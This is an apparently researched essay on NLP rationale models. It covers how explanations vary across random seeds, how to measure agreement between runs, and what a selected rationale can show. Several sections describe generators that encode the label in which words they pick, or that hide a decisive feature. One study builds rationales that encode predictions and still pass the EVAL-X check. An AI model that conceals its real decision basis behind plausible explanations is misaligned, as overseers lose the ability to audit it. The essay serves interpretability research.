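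More seeds would help only if researchers also compared the selected words across runs. The 2026 experiments by Dai and Goebel used ten seeds but measured accuracy, and none of the studies of remedies reports span agreement. On aroma, the perturbed models selected about 15% of the text, close to the share that annotators marked, so their average token F1 of 0.700 guarantees an average span agreement of at least about 0.40. Based on the scores alone, two of these runs could differ in more than half of the words they select.

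## What one trained model's rationale can be trusted to show

How much it matters that two runs select different words depends on what a reader takes a rationale to show. A reader could have any of these claims in mind:

- The predictor received only these words.
- These words are why the whole system, generator and predictor together, gave this label.
- These words are what carries the label in the data.

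A rationale shows which words the predictor received, and this holds in every run because the design enforces it. Whether it also shows what the whole system relied on is doubtful even for a single run, since the generator reads the full text before it selects anything. Disagreement between seeds mainly undermines the claim that the rationale shows which words in the data are evidence for the label.

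### What the guarantee covers

The program blanks out every unselected word before the predictor runs, so the predictor never receives those words, whatever the random seed. Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on codes in clean datasets, call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" and take it to mean that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee still holds when a run has collapsed to selecting the whole text, but then it excludes no words.

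An unselected word can't reach the predictor, but it can still affect the prediction by changing which words the generator selects. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose that "Iran" predicts a negative label in the training data, and that the generator has also learned to imitate human rationales, which avoid such words. The generator can then respond to "Iran" by selecting "disappointed", which leads the predictor to a negative label. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction, even though "Iran" wasn't in the rationale.

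This limits how far anyone can use a rationale to dispute a decision. In another of their examples, a long product review contains both praise and complaints, but the generator selects only the word "nice", which makes the predictor's task trivial. Someone who suspects that a remark about the product's sturdiness affected the outcome can't check this from the rationale, because the generator weighed the praise against the complaints internally.

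### When the generator settles the label

The generator can also learn to encode the label in its choice of words, and the predictor can learn to decode it, even when only one word is selected.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that joint training favours such codes when the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features (such as words or pixels), and the penalty grows with the number of features selected. Under these conditions, the best solution never selects more than one feature, because the generator can classify the input itself and convey the label through which feature it selects.

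Real training may not reach the best solution, but it came close in an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues jointly trained a generator and a predictor using a method called L2X, with the generator selecting just one of each image's 784 pixels. The predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time.

To find out how much of this came from the pixels themselves, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections that kept each pixel with a probability of 0.5. Because these selections didn't depend on the digit, EVAL-X couldn't learn to infer the digit from which pixels were kept. It identified only 11.4% of the digits from L2X's single pixels, hardly better than guessing.

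The evidence from text is weaker. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to predict a rationale model's decision from its mask, without any of the words. The table gives the network's accuracy on four of their datasets.

| Dataset | Random guessing | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| AGNews | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB | 50.0% | 69.1% | not given | 54.2% |
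| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | not given | 38.9% |

As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors use the mask as a signal. FRESH's masks also beat random guessing in every row, although its selector gets no feedback from its predictor and so isn't trained in a way that would encourage a code. Some of the effect could come from where reviews state their verdict. If positive reviews tend to do so in the last sentence, a generator that selects the verdict will pick that sentence more often from positive reviews. On IMDB, though, the 2016 design is 19 points above guessing and FRESH only 4, so a code could still explain part of the difference.

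Liu and colleagues tested for codes by training an attacker, a second generator that selects words to make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker succeeded very often against the 2016 design, but only about 50% of the time when the predictor also learned to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. This suggests that the original predictor relied on patterns that had little to do with the label, although an attacker can also find real evidence for the opposite label in a review with mixed opinions.

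A generator can leave out a decisive feature without using a code. Jethani and colleagues describe a system that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk, but if the blood test is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The generator can use the troponin result to select the appropriate scan, and the predictor can apply the right rule because it knows which scan it received. Troponin then never appears in a rationale, even though it influences every decision. In artificial data with a feature like this, three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

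The hardest codes to detect look like good rationales. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng and colleagues imagine a generator containing a hidden classifier that reads the full text. The generator selects the three most positive words if the classifier labels the text positive, and the three most negative words if it labels the text negative. These rationales would seem sensible to a reader, but they wouldn't show how the hidden classifier reached its answer.

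EVAL-X can fail to detect a rationale that encodes the prediction in its choice of words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built rationales for the Movies reviews by choosing words that are more common with the label already predicted. With only ten tokens, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough to pass the check.

EVAL-X may also score short rationales too low. If it trains on random halves of a 145-word review, its inputs have about 72 words and practically never as few as 15. It could therefore do badly on a short rationale only because the input is much shorter than those it trained on.

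Jethani and colleagues also turn the idea into a training method, REAL-X, whose predictor learns only from random selections. On MNIST it had an accuracy of 93.8%, or 86.7% according to EVAL-X. That comparison favours REAL-X, because EVAL-X and the REAL-X predictor train in the same way. Two radiologists provided more independent support by ranking four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. It is less clear that REAL-X would work for short rationales from long texts, because in the paper that proposed mask perturbation, a predictor that trained first on small random selections learned too little to guide the generator.

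### Small edits that move the rationale

Explaining why the whole system gave a label requires understanding how the generator selects words. Zheng and colleagues tested this by making small edits to film-review sentences from SST. They trained HardKuma and the 2016 design to predict one of five sentiment labels, and both models selected about a quarter of the words.

Each edit replaced one noun, verb or adjective with a word of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". BERT generated words that fitted the sentence, and a synonym dictionary filtered out those with a different meaning. Human raters checked 100 edits and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the original rationale would still have been adequate in all 91. The analysis used only edits that left the model's prediction unchanged.

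| | HardKuma | 2016 design |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Edits that changed the selection of two or more words | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Changes that affected the edited word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

Most of the 2016 design's changes are minor ones in which it selected a word but not its synonym, or the reverse. HardKuma's changes are more serious, because over 70% of them affected words other than the one replaced, often five or more places away.

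People could not predict these changes. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of a model's selections, then tried to match rationales to the original and edited versions of new sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in six.

These edits test one trained model, so they do not measure how selections vary between random seeds. But if swapping one synonym for another changes which words the generator selects, its scores for the competing words must be close, and slightly different training could plausibly reverse their ranking too.

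Zheng and colleagues conclude that the generator itself has to be understandable. Otherwise, they argue, a rationale is no more an explanation than the internal features of an image classifier are. Jacovi and Goldberg would instead have the predictor label the full text first. A selector then looks for a short passage that leads the same predictor to the same label. Because the label came first, the passage can't have been a signal for it.

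This makes the rationale supporting evidence, but it no longer guarantees what the predictor read. Many different passages may also pass the check. Zheng and colleagues object that a predictor may behave arbitrarily when most of a text's words are hidden, although Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by including randomly masked texts in training.

### Explaining one model or explaining the data

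Two runs may predict the same label equally well but select different words. On one view, this doesn't need fixing, because an explanation only has to be true of the model that made the decision. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different symptoms, and each can truthfully explain how. Forcing two different models to give the same explanation would make at least one explanation false.

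The opposing view rests on implementation invariance, the principle that two models should have identical explanations if they give the same output for every possible input. Critics reply that two models can reach the same answer by different procedures. The strict principle also has little bearing on differences between seeds, since two training runs rarely produce models that agree on every input.

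Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, make a weaker and more practical argument. They consider only models whose accuracies don't differ significantly, and only texts that all of these models label the same way. Nothing then favours one model, and therefore its explanation, over the others. They imagine an automated court judgment for which equivalent models would supply many different reasons. Giving the person on trial just one of those reasons would be partly arbitrary, however convincing it sounded.

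I think the two sides are answering different questions. A person who challenges a decision needs to know what the deployed model did, so a rationale from a model that nobody used doesn't help. The deployed model's own rationale may not be enough either, for the reasons above. Other equally accurate models are relevant to a further complaint, that the choice of this model was arbitrary.

A rationale that disappears when the model is retrained with a new random seed is a poor guide for a researcher with a question about the data, such as which passages in a trial report indicate that a treatment worked. When two runs select different passages, both selections may still contain evidence, because a text can have several equally good rationales, but neither selection can be treated as the only evidence. Agreement between runs isn't proof either, since every run might select the same misleading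 correlated words.

### Seed effects in other explanation methods

The same dispute arose earlier over classifiers that have no generator. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, asked whether an explanation applies only to one trained model or to every model trained the same way. They trained two types of network with ten seeds each on seven datasets, and repeated some tests with 100 seeds. In one example, two models gave the same correct answer with high confidence but attended to completely different words.

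On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. If this figure is the Jaccard distance used elsewhere in the paper (one minus the Jaccard score), two models still shared about 57% to 75% of their most important words. Results were similar for explanations based on attention, gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single text.

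Later work found larger disagreements on some tasks. Bogaert and colleagues trained 200 models to distinguish French news reports from opinion pieces, and selected the 100 with the closest accuracies (95.0% to 95.7%). On two short texts, the correlations between word scores from different seeds were 0.13 and 0.38, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. For one article, the explanations from two seeds emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation from a third emphasised the political parties and governments in the story. A much simpler model based on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but was only 88.9% accurate.

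How much explanations vary across seeds depends heavily on the task. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* tested models on ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James", with the name as the label. Explanations were almost identical across seeds. When a random word replaced "James", only the absence of "John" identified the second class, and the stability score for that class fell to about 0.7.

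That score is the correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the others, which is higher than the correlation between two single models. With 100 models, a score of 0.7 means that a typical pair has a correlation of only about 0.5.

Rationale models probably have the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form. A generator can select only words that are present, so if a label depends on something being absent, no selection is better than any other. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a generator could signal this kind of default label by leaving out the evidence for all the other labels.

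Longer units seem to make explanations more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) compared two models that differed only in their initial weights. In one comparison, the top quarter of sentences was identical for 53% of texts, while the top quarter of tokens never was. Some of the agreement on sentences is expected by chance, because the top quarter of a four-sentence text is one sentence, and two random choices would match a quarter of the time. In some of the paper's other comparisons, tokens were the more stable unit.

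Explanation methods can add randomness of their own, but it may be less than the randomness from training. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separately varied the seeds for training the model and extracting the explanation, using data on students in four online courses. Feature importance varied far more with the training seed, and on two of the courses the explanation seed made almost no difference.

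### Measuring agreement between two runs

Someone with a rationale model can run the comparison that published studies have left out. Suppose two runs each select 15 words from a 100-word text and have 3 in common. Together they select 27 different words (15 + 15 − 3), so their Jaccard score is 3/27, or about 0.11.

Two random selections of 15 words from 100 would share 15 × 15/100 = 2.25 words on average, and about 40% of such pairs would share 3 or more, so an overlap of 3 is hardly more than chance.

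Cohen's kappa builds this correction into the score. The two runs agree on the 3 words that both select and the 73 that both leave out, which is 76% of the text. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the runs cover:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.76-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.06$$

The table shows how the scores compare for other overlaps in a 100-word text.

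| Words each run selects | Words in common | Span agreement | Jaccard score | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 95 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The bottom row shows two runs that each select nearly the whole text. Their span agreement and Jaccard score look excellent, but kappa is slightly negative because two random selections of 95 words would overlap just as much. If both runs select everything, kappa is undefined (0/0), so it is still necessary to check the length of the rationales first.

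One text isn't enough to judge a pair of runs. If two runs shared an average of 3 words over 200 such texts, chance would be an implausible explanation, but the agreement would still be very weak. The size of kappa therefore matters more than whether it differs significantly from zero. Five runs give ten pairs to average over, and it makes sense to use only texts that both runs in a pair label the same way.

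The chance calculation assumes that runs select scattered words. Two random 15-word phrases in a 100-word text would not overlap at all about 69% of the time, and would occasionally overlap a lot. Runs may also follow the same pattern regardless of content, such as selecting the opening sentence of every review. A simple way to allow for both is to compare one run's mask on a text with the other run's mask on a different text of the same length. If agreement is as high as when both masks come from the same text, it has little to do with the content of the texts.

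Trained models can also be compared with an untrained one. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, the Jaccard scores for this comparison were 0.12 to 0.28, well below those between pairs of trained models but above zero, so some overlap can occur without any learning.

### What to do when runs disagree

The most honest response is to report all the runs, for example by showing the text once and marking how many of the five runs selected each word. Readers can then see which words are still selected after retraining and whether the runs fall into a few distinct groups. However, this gives people more information to take in, a drawback that *Sensivity* notes for distributions of explanations.

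Keeping only the words that most runs select may leave too few to justify the label. If three runs each select 15 words and each pair of runs shares 3, between 3 and 9 words appear in at least two selections. Omitting relevant words can hurt a classifier's performance. On MultiRC, Carton and colleagues found that a classifier did better with human rationales than with the full text until they had removed about 40% of the marked words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

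Combining runs also breaks the guarantee about the predictor's input. Each of the three predictors received its own run's 15 words, and none received the combined rationale alone, so the combined rationale is not the basis of any prediction. To restore the guarantee, a researcher has to train a new predictor on the combined rationales and use its predictions from then on. (Keeping every word that any run selects preserves a looser guarantee if the three predictors vote on the label, since none of them received anything else. But in this example it means showing 36 to 39 words instead of 15.)

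Jethani and colleagues warn that a new predictor trained on a generator's selections can learn whatever code they contain. Voting across runs might weaken a code that only one run uses, but it isn't guaranteed to. In the *Goodhart's Law* experiments, rationales that encoded the predictions of four models combined by majority vote also passed the EVAL-X check once they were 50 tokens long. The vote could also change with another set of seeds. A researcher can test this by forming two separate groups of runs and comparing their combined rationales.

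Another option is to abstain. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) trains about ten models and gives no prediction when their votes are too divided. On seven datasets, this method usually abstained on 1% to 5% of cases, and it made feature-importance scores more consistent. A rationale model could give its label without a rationale when its training runs select words that differ too much.

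Madhyastha and Jain try to make single runs more alike instead. Their method keeps a running average of a network's weights during training and restarts each pass through the data from that average. This cut the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds by 72% on average and made attention more consistent. It sometimes lowered accuracy, as on one set of hospital records, where it fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. The guarantee would still hold if the method were applied to a rationale model, because the result is still one generator and one predictor, but they tested it only on ordinary classifiers.

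Training on human rationales is the most direct way to make runs agree on their explanations, since every run gets the same target, but it does not reliably make their predicted labels more consistent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* trained ordinary classifiers with three seeds, with and without a penalty that pulled attention towards human-marked words. It measured label agreement between seeds with a version of kappa for more than two raters. With the penalty, agreement rose on 10 of 14 task versions for BERT and on 8 for Pythia, another language model. The largest gain was 0.09 and the largest drop was 0.06.

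Human markings can also reveal the label. In E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human-marked words, annotators followed different instructions for each label. Carton and colleagues found that a classifier trained partly on the marked words was almost 100% accurate when given only those words, and they suspect it had learned to recognise which instructions the annotators had followed.

Agreement produced this way is also weak evidence of why the system gave a label. In the Iran film example, the generator learned from human rationales to select "disappointed", but "Iran" determined the outcome. The generator could learn to do this with every seed, and the runs would then agree perfectly on a rationale that omits "Iran".
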